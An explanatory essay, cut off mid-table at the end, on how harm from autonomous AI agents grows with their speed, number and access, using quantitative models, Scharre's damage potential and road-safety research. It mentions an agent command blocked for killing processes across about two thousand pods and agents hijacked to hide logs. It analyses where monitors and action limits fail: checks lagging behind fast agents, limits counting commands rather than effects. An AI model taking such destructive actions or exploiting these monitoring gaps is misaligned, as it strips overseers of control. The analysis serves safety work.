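# How harm from autonomous agents grows with the speed and reach of their actions

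## The question and the quantities it turns on

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments, with people approving few or none of the steps. When a chatbot gives bad advice, someone can still decide not to follow it, but an agent may have already acted on the same mistake. The basic worry, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), is that less human oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wanted.

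Agents can also work faster than a person can follow, many copies can run at once, and some have access to systems that thousands of people depend on. Each of these seems likely to make a mistake more harmful, and the increase can, at least in principle, be measured. An agent that works twice as fast may do twice the damage, more than twice, or exactly as much as before per finished piece of work.

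### How fast, how many and how widely connected

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines it broadly as an AI system with tools for actions such as running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents. The tools are the part that matters for harm, because a language model without them may be just as prone to error but can only produce text.

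Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some tools only read or analyse data, while others change something outside the agent, like a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from download counts, and a downloaded tool may go unused, so the percentages are rough, but the upward trend is harder to doubt. Software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

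A search that Anthropic announced in September 2026 provides some numbers. Claude agents had found an uncharacterised enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked over 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one family, an average of between two and three a second, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and kept 20. The discovery soon became controversial, as Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), but that doesn't change the size of the search.

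It was also among the safest kinds of agent work, because the agents read databases and proposed hypotheses while human scientists did every laboratory experiment. A single agent with the administrator password to a hospital's records could do far more damage than all 950 of these agents.

Commercial products now offer similar numbers to ordinary customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can start "tens to hundreds" of subagents (helper copies that each do part of the job) in one session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The developer Jarred Sumner used the feature to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, producing roughly 750,000 lines of new code in eleven days, or about 68,000 lines a day. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* advertises up to 300 subagents at once and more than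 4,000 tool calls in a single task. In October 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of agents for 32 minutes on one question about a Parkinson-like disease, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*.

Everyday use was more modest at the start of 2026. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

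### Four quantities

*Action rate* (r) is the number of consequential actions one agent takes per second. Deleting a file counts as consequential, but reading one doesn't. The DNA search was fast, but its action rate was close to zero.

*Parallelism* (N) is the number of agents acting at the same time, which can be much smaller than the number that take part in a job. When the Claude Code feature launched in May 2026, a run could use up to 1,000 subagents but only sixteen at a time, according to Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*. Sixteen is the relevant figure for the damage done in the minutes before anyone reacts. The 950 in the DNA search is also a total, so N was at most 950 there.

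*Blast radius* is everything that one action or one failing agent can affect, given the agent's access. The average damage from one faulty action (b) rises with blast radius. For example, a delete command that is a nuisance in a scratch folder is a disaster in a company's live database.

*Stop time* (T) runs from an agent's first harmful action until someone or something effectively stops it. It can be very long even if the stop button works instantly, because someone first has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and decide to intervene. Even after they intervene, the agent isn't effectively stopped if the harm continues because queued payments still go out or other copies keep running.

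An agent that makes two bad changes a second for five minutes makes 600 of them. Doubling the rate, the number of agents, or the time before the agents are stopped doubles the number of bad changes. Anyone who claims that harm grows faster than in proportion to these quantities has to explain where the additional harm comes from.

### What "faster than linear" means

Harm grows linearly with speed if doubling the speed doubles the harm. It grows faster than linearly if doubling the speed more than doubles it. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost this much:

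- at 10 actions a minute, 100 dollars of damage an hour
- at 20 actions a minute, 400 dollars of damage an hour

Linear growth would have given 200 dollars. Harm instead rose fourfold, which is two to the power of two, so it has an *exponent* of 2 here. An exponent of 1 would mean that harm grew in proportion to speed, and an exponent of 0 would mean that speed made no difference.

Counting the same damage per task instead of per hour lowers the exponent. If a task takes 600 actions, the slow agent finishes one an hour and the fast agent finishes two. Damage per task is then 100 dollars at the slow speed and 200 at the fast speed, so the exponent drops from 2 to 1 even though nothing about the agent has changed. If hourly damage had only doubled, damage per task would have stayed at 100 dollars, which is an exponent of 0.

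In general, if harm per hour grows as r to the power k, and tasks per hour grow in proportion to r, then harm per task grows as r to the power k − 1. This assumes that a task takes the same number of actions at any speed. That is reasonable for one agent that runs faster, but less so for large groups, where several agents may attempt the same work or check one another's results.

People who argue about fast agents can easily misunderstand each other if some mean harm per hour and others mean harm per task. An agent that works twice as fast may do twice the harm per hour even if its speed doesn't affect the safety of any given task. Which measure to use depends partly on who is asking. A firm with a thousand invoices to process should care about harm per task, since it wants all of them processed whether the agent is fast or slow. A bystander who bears the agent's mistakes but gets nothing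 from its work has more reason to care about harm per hour.

### Wiener on slow people and fast machines

The worry that people may react too slowly to control their machines predates autonomous agents. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised it in *Science* in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that people can change a machine's course at any time because they made it. Wiener granted that machines are open to human criticism in theory, but he argued that the criticism may arrive long after it is useful. "The very slowness of our human actions" may then nullify our control, as when a driver reacts too late to avoid hitting a wall.

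Wiener thought the operator's problem was more a lack of information than a lack of power. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the brain gets no signals about the body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late.

Wiener's best example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A person could have seen each bottle come off the line, but the factory made bottles faster than the owner could find out whether anyone was buying them. Wiener was therefore measuring a machine's pace against the time people take to find out and respond (r against T, in the terms above). In this sense, an agent working at a modest speed can be too fast if nobody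 looks at its work.

He wrote that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He proposed this remedy instead of slowing the machine. He treated control as either working or coming too late, and offered no measure of how harm grows with speed.

### Scharre's damage potential

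Military analysis produced something closer to a measure. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined *damage potential* as the amount of damage a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it. It depends on six factors, counting the number of identical weapons in service, which Scharre treats as a separate, aggregate damage potential. Each factor has a fairly close counterpart in software.

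| Factor | In a weapon | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent hazard | Armament and type of target: a 2,000-pound bomb or a taser | Damage per faulty action (b): a wrong payment or a wrong draft |
| Delay before correction | Time from failure until the operator can act | Stop time (T) |
| Speed of engagement | How quickly one attack follows another | Action rate (r) |
| Magazine depth | Total ordnance on board | The stock at risk (S), the most that one incident can destroy: an account balance, a spending limit, a set of records |
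| Geographic reach | The area the weapon can cover | Blast radius: the systems that the agent's passwords and permissions open |
| Number of identical systems | All weapons of that type in operation | Copies running at once (N), and other agents built on the same model |

The comparison between weapons and software agents is most instructive on magazine depth. In Scharre's extreme case, a malfunctioning weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, as every weapon eventually does. A software agent has no such built-in limit unless someone has set a budget or a quota. Without one, the damage stops when nothing within reach is left to damage. Scharre also reasons that a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type. This applies almost unchanged to agents, and Stein makes the same point about them, since many share a few underlying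 models.

Inherent hazard carries over less well from weapons to agents, because weapons exist to destroy things and most of what agents do is routine and reversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, and it labelled only 0.8% as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

### Three kinds of control

The length of the delay depends on the human's role, and Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. In *semi-autonomous* operation (a human "in the loop"), the machine performs a step, then waits for approval before it continues. In *supervised* operation (a human "on the loop"), it keeps going unless the person watching intervenes. In *fully autonomous* operation (a human "out of the loop"), nobody can watch and intervene while it works.

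Each arrangement implies a different stop time. A person who must approve every step can stop a run of bad actions after the first, provided that they have enough information to judge and are not just clicking "yes". Under supervision, the stop time is the time the supervisor needs to notice, understand and respond, plus any communication delay. Without supervision, it lasts until the job ends and someone sees the result. The same machine can also move between arrangements. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while its owner is out and becomes supervised once the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone.

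Speed can make human supervision ineffective without anyone changing a setting. Scharre imagines a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake for the human. These add a real safeguard at low speed with an attentive person in the seat, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive one, they give "merely the illusion of control". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre extended the argument from single machines to whole conflicts, noting that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, while battlefields have no equivalent.

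Users are already moving from approving agents' actions to supervising them. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which may well be right, but some interruptions have nothing to do with safety (17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive). A count of interruptions also doesn't measure the stop time, which is how long a fault had been running when the user stepped in and would be the most useful figure to have.

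Damage potential measures how bad a failure gets, and Scharre treats the probability of failure separately. If everything else is fixed, damage potential grows in proportion to speed. Harm would grow faster than that only if speed also affected something else, such as how often failures begin or how long people take to stop them.

### Why the answer matters for policy

A *throttle* is any limit on how many actions an agent, or a group of agents, may take in a given time. Whether throttles are worth having depends heavily on whether speed affects the harm per task. If it does not, halving an agent's speed halves both the harm and the work done per hour. If the work still needs doing, the agent runs for twice as long and does the same total harm, so the throttle only delays harm.

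If harm per task rises with speed, slowing the agent down reduces damage but delays the work. In the example above, a thousand tasks cause 200,000 dollars of damage at the fast speed and 100,000 dollars at the slow speed, but the slow agent needs 500 more hours. Slowing down is worthwhile if each hour of delay costs less than 200 dollars.

Even then, the benefit depends on when the agent stops. If a person catches the fault after ten minutes however fast the agent works, a slower agent will have done less damage by then. But if nobody checks until the job is finished, a throttle only delays the same damage.

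## A model of the damage done before an agent is stopped

The harm an agent does in a day, or during a task, depends on both how often failures begin and Scharre's damage potential. The following model combines the two. It does not come from a published source, and it is kept simple so that readers can check how each assumption changes the exponent.

### One incident

Suppose an agent that should archive old customer records starts deleting current ones instead, and carries on until someone stops it. Each wrong deletion does b dollars of damage on average, the agent makes r deletions a second, and T seconds pass before the stop takes effect. The incident then costs

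b × r × T

up to a maximum of S, the stock at risk, because the damage ends when there are no records left to delete.

If b is $10 and the stop time is ten minutes, an agent that makes one wrong deletion a second will make 600 and do $6,000 of damage. At ten a second, it will make 6,000 and do $60,000 of damage. So far, this calculation only puts numbers into damage potential, which grows in proportion to speed.

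Both b and T are averages, and rare events can dominate them. If the only actions that cost anything were the 0.8% that Anthropic labelled irreversible, an average of $10 would mean that 992 faulty actions in a thousand were free and the other eight cost $1,250 each. A ten-minute incident at one action a second would then include about five of the expensive ones. (This assumes that a failing agent takes the same mix of actions as a healthy one, which may well be wrong.)

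The stop time can be even more lopsided. Suppose a team stops 99 out of 100 faults within a minute, but the last one runs for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. The average stop time is then about 37 minutes, nearly all of it due to that one fault. A team that only knows its typical response time will badly underestimate the harm.

### How often incidents begin

Let p, the *fault probability*, be the chance that any one action starts a run of harmful ones. N agents working at rate r take N × r actions a second between them, so incidents begin at a rate of p × N × r per second. Multiplying this by the cost of an incident gives

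expected harm per second = (p × N × r) × (b × r × T) = p × N × b × T × r²

A faster agent has more chances to go wrong each hour, and it does more damage each time before anyone stops it. Harm per hour therefore grows with the square of the action rate r, but only linearly with N, b and T.

Harm per task is proportional to r. A task that takes 600 actions has 600 chances to go wrong at any speed, so raising r increases only the size of each incident.

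Here is what the formula gives for one agent with p at one in a million, b at $10 and T at 600 seconds:

| | 1 action a second | 10 actions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one incident | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Average time between incidents | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| Expected harm per day | $518 | $51,840 |
| Expected harm per action | 0.6 cents | 6 cents |
| Expected harm per 600-action task | $3.60 | $36 |

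The faster agent does a hundred times more harm per day and ten times more per action. The inputs are round numbers rather than measurements, so the dollar amounts mean little. But the ratios hold for any values of p, b and T, provided that these are the same at both speeds and that incidents are rare. (They are rare here, as even the fast agent spends well under 1% of its time failing.)

Ten slow agents are therefore safer than one fast one. Ten agents that each take one action a second take as many actions a day as a single agent that takes ten a second, and they start incidents just as often. However, each slow agent takes only 600 bad actions before someone stops it, compared with 6,000 for the fast one. Together, the slow agents do $5,184 of harm a day, while the fast agent does $51,840. This assumes that the slow agents fail independently, and that a person watching ten agents can stop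 one of them as quickly as a person watching only one.

Under this formula, people would have to stop the fast agent in one minute instead of ten for it to do no more harm per task than the slow one. For it to do no more harm per day, they would have to stop it within six seconds.

Engineers who run large online services already estimate risk in a similar way. Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy* calculates expected loss from likelihood, measured by the average time between failures, and impact, measured by the average time to recover. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a guide to checking whether a service can meet its reliability targets, adds the share of users affected and splits recovery into time to detect and time to repair. Its time to detect includes delays in the monitoring itself. If an alert relies on logs that arrive five minutes late, an agent that makes ten bad changes a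 second will make another 3,000 before it is detected.

With an agent, r appears twice in this familiar calculation because the action rate affects both how often failures happen and how much damage they do per minute. For a website outage, the damage per minute depends mainly on how many people use the site, and engineers can estimate it separately from how often outages happen.

### When speed matters less

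The exponent of 2 relies on the assumption that a fault continues until someone intervenes. Many errors don't continue. An agent entering invoices may mistype one amount and get the next one right. If every error is isolated, harm per hour is p × N × r × b, which is proportional to speed, and harm per task doesn't depend on speed.

An agent that misunderstands which currency to use will get every invoice wrong until someone notices, and the basic formula applies to errors like this. Whether slowing agents down makes each task safer therefore depends heavily on which kind of error causes most of the damage.

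The exponent also falls when an incident reaches the cap. Suppose the records in the earlier example are worth $30,000 in total. At five deletions a second, the agent destroys all of them in exactly ten minutes. A faster agent destroys them sooner, but each incident still costs $30,000, so above that speed only the number of incidents rises with r. Going from ten to twenty actions a second doubles the expected daily harm, from $25,920 to $51,840, and leaves harm per task unchanged. The uncapped formula would have quadrupled the daily harm.

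The Harpy, a munition that Scharre discusses, illustrates the cap. It circles over an area looking for radars and destroys itself by crashing into one. If its targeting fails, it can hit at most one wrong target, however fast it acts.

In the extreme case, a software agent destroys everything with a single command, such as one that deletes a whole database. The damage reaches S with the first action, so a faster off switch doesn't help. Slowing the agent down reduces how often it issues such commands per hour, but not per task.

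Speed also matters less if something stops the agent after a fixed number of actions rather than after a fixed time. If a check always stops the agent after K harmful actions, the total harm is b × K whether those actions took a minute or a millisecond. Harm per task then doesn't depend on r, though harm per hour is proportional to it.

Ordinary software has had safeguards like this for years. Microsoft's Entra Connect Sync copies changes from an organisation's own directory of user accounts to the cloud. By default, it blocks any export with more than 500 deletions. It stops before deleting anything, so how fast it could have deleted the accounts makes no difference. But a mistaken export with 499 deletions still goes through in full, and another can follow in the next cycle.

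Some agents have a similar limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also counts steps, scoring monitors by how many pass between an agent's first harmful step and the alarm. If that delay is a fixed number of steps, it takes less time when the agent acts faster, so the damage depends on one lower power of the rate.

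This only works if the check keeps up with the agent. A monitor that takes two seconds to judge an action, and doesn't make the agent wait, will be two actions behind an agent that takes one action a second and 200 behind one that takes a hundred. The count in Claude Code also excludes harmful actions that the classifier fails to block. The damage from those continues until someone notices, as in the basic model.

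What the limit counts also matters. One command that the classifier blocked inside Anthropic would have killed processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. A limit on the number of commands would have counted that as one. Microsoft's limit is better in this respect because it counts the accounts that would be deleted rather than the commands that delete them.

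Many real safeguards depend on both a number of actions and a length of time. Suppose an alarm goes off after 100 bad actions, and a person then needs a minute to stop the agent. At one action a second, the incident involves 160 bad actions. At ten a second it involves 700, only 4.4 times as many. At low speeds most of the damage happens before the alarm, so speed hardly affects the size of an incident. At high speeds most of it happens while the person is reacting, and the exponent for harm per hour rises back towards 2.

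### When speed matters more

Harm can also rise faster than the basic formula suggests, for example when people can undo only a limited number of actions. Suppose an agent deletes files by mistake, and the recycle bin holds 60 files, permanently removing the oldest whenever it needs room. If G is the number of actions that people can undo, the loss is

b × (r × T − G)

or nothing at all if r × T is no more than G.

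Take a stop time of 30 seconds and a bin that holds 60 files:

- at 2 deletions a second, the agent deletes 60 files and the user gets all of them back
- at 3 a second, it deletes 90 and 30 are gone for good
- at 4 a second, it deletes 120 and 60 are gone for good

Increasing the agent's speed by a third, from three deletions a second to four, doubles the loss. Over that range, the exponent is about 2.4 for harm per task and 3.4 for harm per hour, because incidents also begin a third more often. The exponents are even larger close to the threshold. Far above it, the 60 recoverable files hardly matter and the exponents return to about 1 and 2.

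An agent in this situation can look safe for a long time. At two deletions a second, every mistake is recoverable, and the agent's owner may conclude that the backups are good enough. A modest increase in speed then causes permanent losses, even though the agent is no more error-prone than before.

The sharp rise occurs because the bin holds a fixed number of files. If the bin instead kept every file for 30 days, any mistake someone noticed within that time could be fully undone, however fast the agent had been deleting. Limiting undo by time rather than by number of items therefore protects against fast agents.

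Harm also grows faster than r² if speed increases any of the quantities that the formula holds fixed, because the exponents add. For example, if the fault probability rose with the square root of the action rate, the exponent for harm per hour would be 2.5. If people took twice as long to stop an agent because they had twice as many actions to follow, the exponent would be 3.

A company that comes to trust its agents might run them faster, deploy more of them and give them wider access, so speed, numbers and reach may all increase together. Under the basic formula, doubling r, N and b multiplies expected harm per hour by sixteen (four from r and two each from N and b). Expected harm per task rises fourfold, because it doesn't depend on the number of agents.

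### Nagaraj and Lee's decomposition

Two economists in the US Federal Reserve System have proposed a different way of splitting up the harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank then loses, times the amount outstanding. Their version for an agent is

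expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity here means the damage that remains after any repair. To calculate it, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the size of the harm by one minus its recoverability. Recoverability is the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. In their model, the blast radius includes permissions that the agent holds but doesn't normally use, because an attacker may activate them.

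They write the probability of at least one harmful action as

1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance that any one step is harmful. T is not the stop time here, but the number of steps the agent takes.

Doubling T, the number of steps an agent is left alone, can at most double the probability that it does harm. An extra step raises the probability only in cases where nothing has gone wrong yet, so each step adds slightly less than the one before (the probability is concave in T). Nagaraj and Lee are therefore mistaken when they remark that doubling T raises this probability "super-linearly at small h", which would mean that twice as many steps make harm more than twice as likely.

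This holds for their own numbers. Doubling the number of steps from 12 to 24 nearly doubles the probability of at least one harmful action when h is 0.004, from 4.7% to 9.2%, but raises it only from 90.8% to 99.1% when h is 0.18.

In a later chapter of the same work, Nagaraj and Lee get this right by counting every harmful action instead of asking whether there was at least one. The expected harm is then exactly proportional to how long the agent runs, if conditions stay constant. Their calculation covers isolated harmful actions, like the mistyped invoice. It leaves out faults that continue until someone stops them, which produce the second power of r in the model above.

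Someone who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, and may also suppress the logs that would reveal them and gain access to more systems. The three factors then rise together, so multiplying their separate averages underestimates the damage. Banks call this kind of correlation *wrong-way risk*.

To illustrate their formula, Nagaraj and Lee simulated half a million customer sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of them. An attack raised the chance of a harmful step from 0.004 to 0.18, cut recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and made the blast radius two and a half times as large. By their formula, an attacked session is about 19 times as likely to include at least one harmful action, and the share of damage left unrepaired is five times as large. Including the larger blast radius, the expected harm of an attacked session is about 240 times that of an ordinary one.

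The full simulation also included rare, irreversible money transfers. Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average in the simulation was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee say they chose all these parameters for illustration, so the 2.12 ratio isn't an estimate for any real system. The direction of the error is more reliable, because multiplying the averages underestimates the loss when the factors rise together.

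The same warning applies to the simpler model. An attacker may raise p, pick the actions with the highest b and lengthen T by hiding, so a firm that measures p, b and T when there is no attack and multiplies the results will underestimate the harm. These changes increase the harm at every speed but don't by themselves change the exponent for r.

Nagaraj and Lee also derive a condition similar to the undo threshold. Monitoring can keep an agent within safe limits only if detecting a problem and reacting to it takes less time than the agent takes to drift outside those limits. In the recycle bin example, the agent takes G divided by r seconds to drift outside them, which is 30 seconds at two deletions a second and 20 seconds at three. A person who needs 30 seconds to detect the problem and react is at the limit for the first agent and too slow for the second.

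They prove that no amount of monitoring lowers the probability of harm that is complete the moment it happens, and that only making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent does. The proof assumes that monitoring can react only after the event, so it doesn't cover checks that can refuse an action beforehand, like the ones in Entra Connect Sync and Claude Code.

### Exponents under different assumptions

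The table gives the exponents for harm per hour, and for r also those for harm per task.

| Assumption | r, per hour | r, per task | N, per hour | b, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault continues until someone stops it after a fixed time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every error is isolated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every incident destroys the whole stock at risk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, but harm is proportional to S |
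| A check stops the agent after a fixed number of harmful actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An alarm goes off after a fixed number of harmful actions, then a person needs a fixed time | Between 1 and 2 | Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People can undo a fixed number of actions, and the agent exceeds it | Above 2, approaching 2 at high speed | Above 1, approaching 1 at high speed | 1 | 1 |
| Stop time grows in proportion to the total number of actions per second (N × r) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
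| A fault in one agent spreads to all N copies at once | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

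## What road speed research found, and how much of it carries over

Road safety researchers have studied how harm grows with speed for more than fifty years, mostly by counting crashes before and after a change in the speed limit. They have found that harm, especially deaths, rises by a much larger percentage than speed does. Most of that increase comes from the physics of heavy moving objects, so we shouldn't expect the researchers' exponents to apply to AI agents.

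### The power model

After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, it spent several years trying out different speed limits on rural roads. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, explains the formula that grew out of those trials, the *power model*:

crashes after = crashes before × (speed after ÷ speed before)^k

Speed here means the average speed of traffic, which usually changes less than the speed limit does. The exponent k is 2 for crashes that injure anyone, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 4 for crashes that kill someone.

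If average speed falls by 10%, from 100 km/h to 90 km/h, the model predicts:

- 19% fewer injury crashes (0.9² = 0.81)
- 27% fewer serious or fatal crashes (0.9³ = 0.73)
- 34% fewer fatal crashes (0.9⁴ = 0.66)

Deaths should fall slightly more than fatal crashes do, because slower crashes also kill fewer people each.

Few of the early trials measured how fast people drove before and after, so they were a weak basis for exact exponents. A better test came in 1979, when Sweden lowered some limits from 110 to 90 km/h to save fuel and average speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. The power model predicted 20% fewer injury crashes and 36% fewer fatal ones. Injury crashes actually fell by 25% and fatal crashes by 52%, though the confidence interval for fatal crashes ran from 10% to 90%.

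### Why faster driving does more harm

A driver takes a moment to react to a hazard, and the car doesn't slow down until they brake. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 21 m | 42 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 14 m | 55 m |
| Total stopping distance | 35 m | 97 m |

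Reaction distance is speed multiplied by reaction time, so it doubles when speed doubles. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it quadruples. The energy absorbed in a crash also grows with the square of the speed.

A small difference in speed can decide whether there is a crash. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops just in time to avoid an obstacle 35 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the same car with the same driver is still doing about 42 km/h when it hits the obstacle. *Using Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024), a guide for road engineers in New Zealand, gives 20 to 30 km/h as the highest impact speed at which a pedestrian can expect to avoid serious injury.

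Nilsson based the exponents on kinetic energy. He assumed the number of injury crashes grows with the square of speed, and so does the chance that an injury crash is fatal. Multiplying the two gives the fourth power for fatal crashes. He chose 3 for serious crashes because they are more common than fatal ones and rarer than slight ones, so their exponent should lie between 2 and 4.

More kinetic energy clearly makes a collision deadlier, but it is less obvious why the number of collisions should rise in exact proportion to that energy. The exponents therefore depend more on the data than on the physics.

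### How well the exponents hold up

*The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) combined 526 estimates from 115 studies. The power model fit them well, but speed had a smaller effect in towns than on rural roads.

Cameron and Elvik (2010), in *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma*, concluded that the model works for rural highways and freeways but doesn't transfer directly to main roads in towns. In the version of their results that Frith and Tate reproduce, the exponent for deaths and serious injuries combined is 1.6 on main urban roads, 2.5 on rural highways and 4.9 on freeways.

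Frith and Tate point out that freeways are nevertheless the safest roads overall. A road can have a high exponent and still have little harm, because the exponent measures only how strongly harm responds to speed.

Cars have become much safer since Nilsson's trials, which might have weakened the effect of speed. To check, *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies with data from after 2000. It included only changes in speed limits or enforcement, leaving out measures such as speed humps, which change the road as well as the speed. That left 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, far fewer than in the earlier reviews.

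The pooled exponents were about 4.4 for deaths and 2.4 for injury crashes, so the effect of speed hadn't weakened. The estimates had a long tail of very high values, which can be a sign that studies with unwelcome results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the exponents only slightly, to 4.3 and 2.2.

Some of the individual estimates are implausible. On one set of Swedish roads, deaths rose by 44% while average speed rose from 84.6 to 84.8 km/h, which implies an exponent of about 155. When speed barely changes, chance variation in deaths can produce an enormous exponent. The pooled figure gives such estimates almost no weight, but the same problem will affect any attempt to measure an exponent for agents from a small change in their speed.

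Elvik and colleagues also grouped the estimates by starting speed and joined the groups into a single curve. The full curve implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would prevent about 95% of deaths, which they considered implausible. They therefore preferred curves limited to starting speeds of 95 km/h or less. These gave exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes, which they call the best current estimates. The pooled figures are probably a safer guide, because an error in one group carries over into every later point on the curve.

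| Source of the exponent | Deaths | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | A little over 4 | 2 |
| Elvik, rural roads and freeways | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elvik, urban and residential roads | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Elvik and colleagues, pooled | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Elvik and colleagues, fitted curve | 5.5 | 3.9 |

The urban exponent for deaths is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.5. But in every source, the exponent for deaths is well above the one for injury crashes, which suggests that much of the harm from speed comes from worse crashes rather than more crashes.

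Lower limits change the spread of speeds as well as the average. Frith and Tate note that the standard deviation of speeds on Swedish motorways fell from 14.0 to 10.5 km/h in 1979. Some of the benefit may have come from fewer extremely fast drivers, and an exponent based on average speed can't separate that effect from the effect of a lower average.

### Lower limits in towns

Two of the studies that Elvik and colleagues included show how much the results for towns can vary. After South Australia lowered its default urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h, average speed on one group of roads fell from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h and injury crashes fell by 23%. On residential streets in Canada where the limit went from 50 to 40 km/h, average speed fell by a similar amount, from 50.5 to 47.2 km/h, but injury crashes halved.

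The Canadian result implies an exponent of about 10. British speed camera studies from 2004 and 2005, at similar starting speeds, found exponents of only 1.4 to 1.5. Elvik and colleagues suggest that better cars may be part of the reason. An older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while a car with stability control and emergency braking might avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. The safer car crashes less often, but its risk of crashing depends more on speed.

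The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. They also list the South Australian exponent as 6.5, but that figure is for deaths. Their data give about 3.8 for injury crashes, which is what the British and Canadian studies measured. The exponents still rise over time, but speed cameras and new speed limits are different measures, and a halving of crashes probably had other causes besides a 3 km/h drop in speed.

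The idea is still plausible, and it fits the agent model, where the recycle bin reduces harm at every speed but makes the remaining harm rise more steeply as the agent gets faster.

### An exponent that changes with speed

The power model implies that a given percentage cut in speed has the same effect at any starting speed, so slowing from 100 to 75 km/h should prevent the same share of fatal crashes as slowing from 20 to 15 km/h. Elvik (2013), in *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, found this implausible because very few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone.

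He compared the power model with an exponential one, in which the effect depends on the number of kilometres per hour instead of the percentage:

crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × (speed after − speed before))

He estimated β at 0.069 for fatal crashes and 0.034 for injury crashes. At the fatal-crash value, lowering speed by 10 km/h prevents about half of fatal crashes, whatever the starting speed. In the power model with an exponent of 4, the share prevented is 34% for a cut from 100 to 90 km/h and 59% for a cut from 50 to 40 km/h.

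In the exponential model, the exponent at a given speed is β times that speed. For fatal crashes, it is about 3.5 at 50 km/h and 6.9 at 100 km/h, so the model fits the weaker effects in towns without a separate rule.

Both models fitted the data extremely well, although Elvik acknowledged that this was probably partly because the data were grouped. He favoured the exponential model overall, though the power model fitted fatal crashes slightly better in one of the two analyses. The choice matters most at high speeds, where the exponential curve is much steeper.

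The same caution applies to agents. An exponent that fits the harm well at one to ten actions a second could be quite wrong at a hundred if the undo limit or the stock at risk lies between ten and a hundred.

### Which parts apply to agents

Road researchers generally compare crashes over the same amount of driving, so their exponents correspond to harm per task. The basic agent model gives an exponent of 1 for harm per task. The square law for agents applies only to harm per hour, so its resemblance to the square law for injury crashes is a coincidence.

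Going through the physics piece by piece shows where the rest of the road exponent comes from.

| On the road | Closest equivalent for an agent | How it grows with speed |
|---|---|---|
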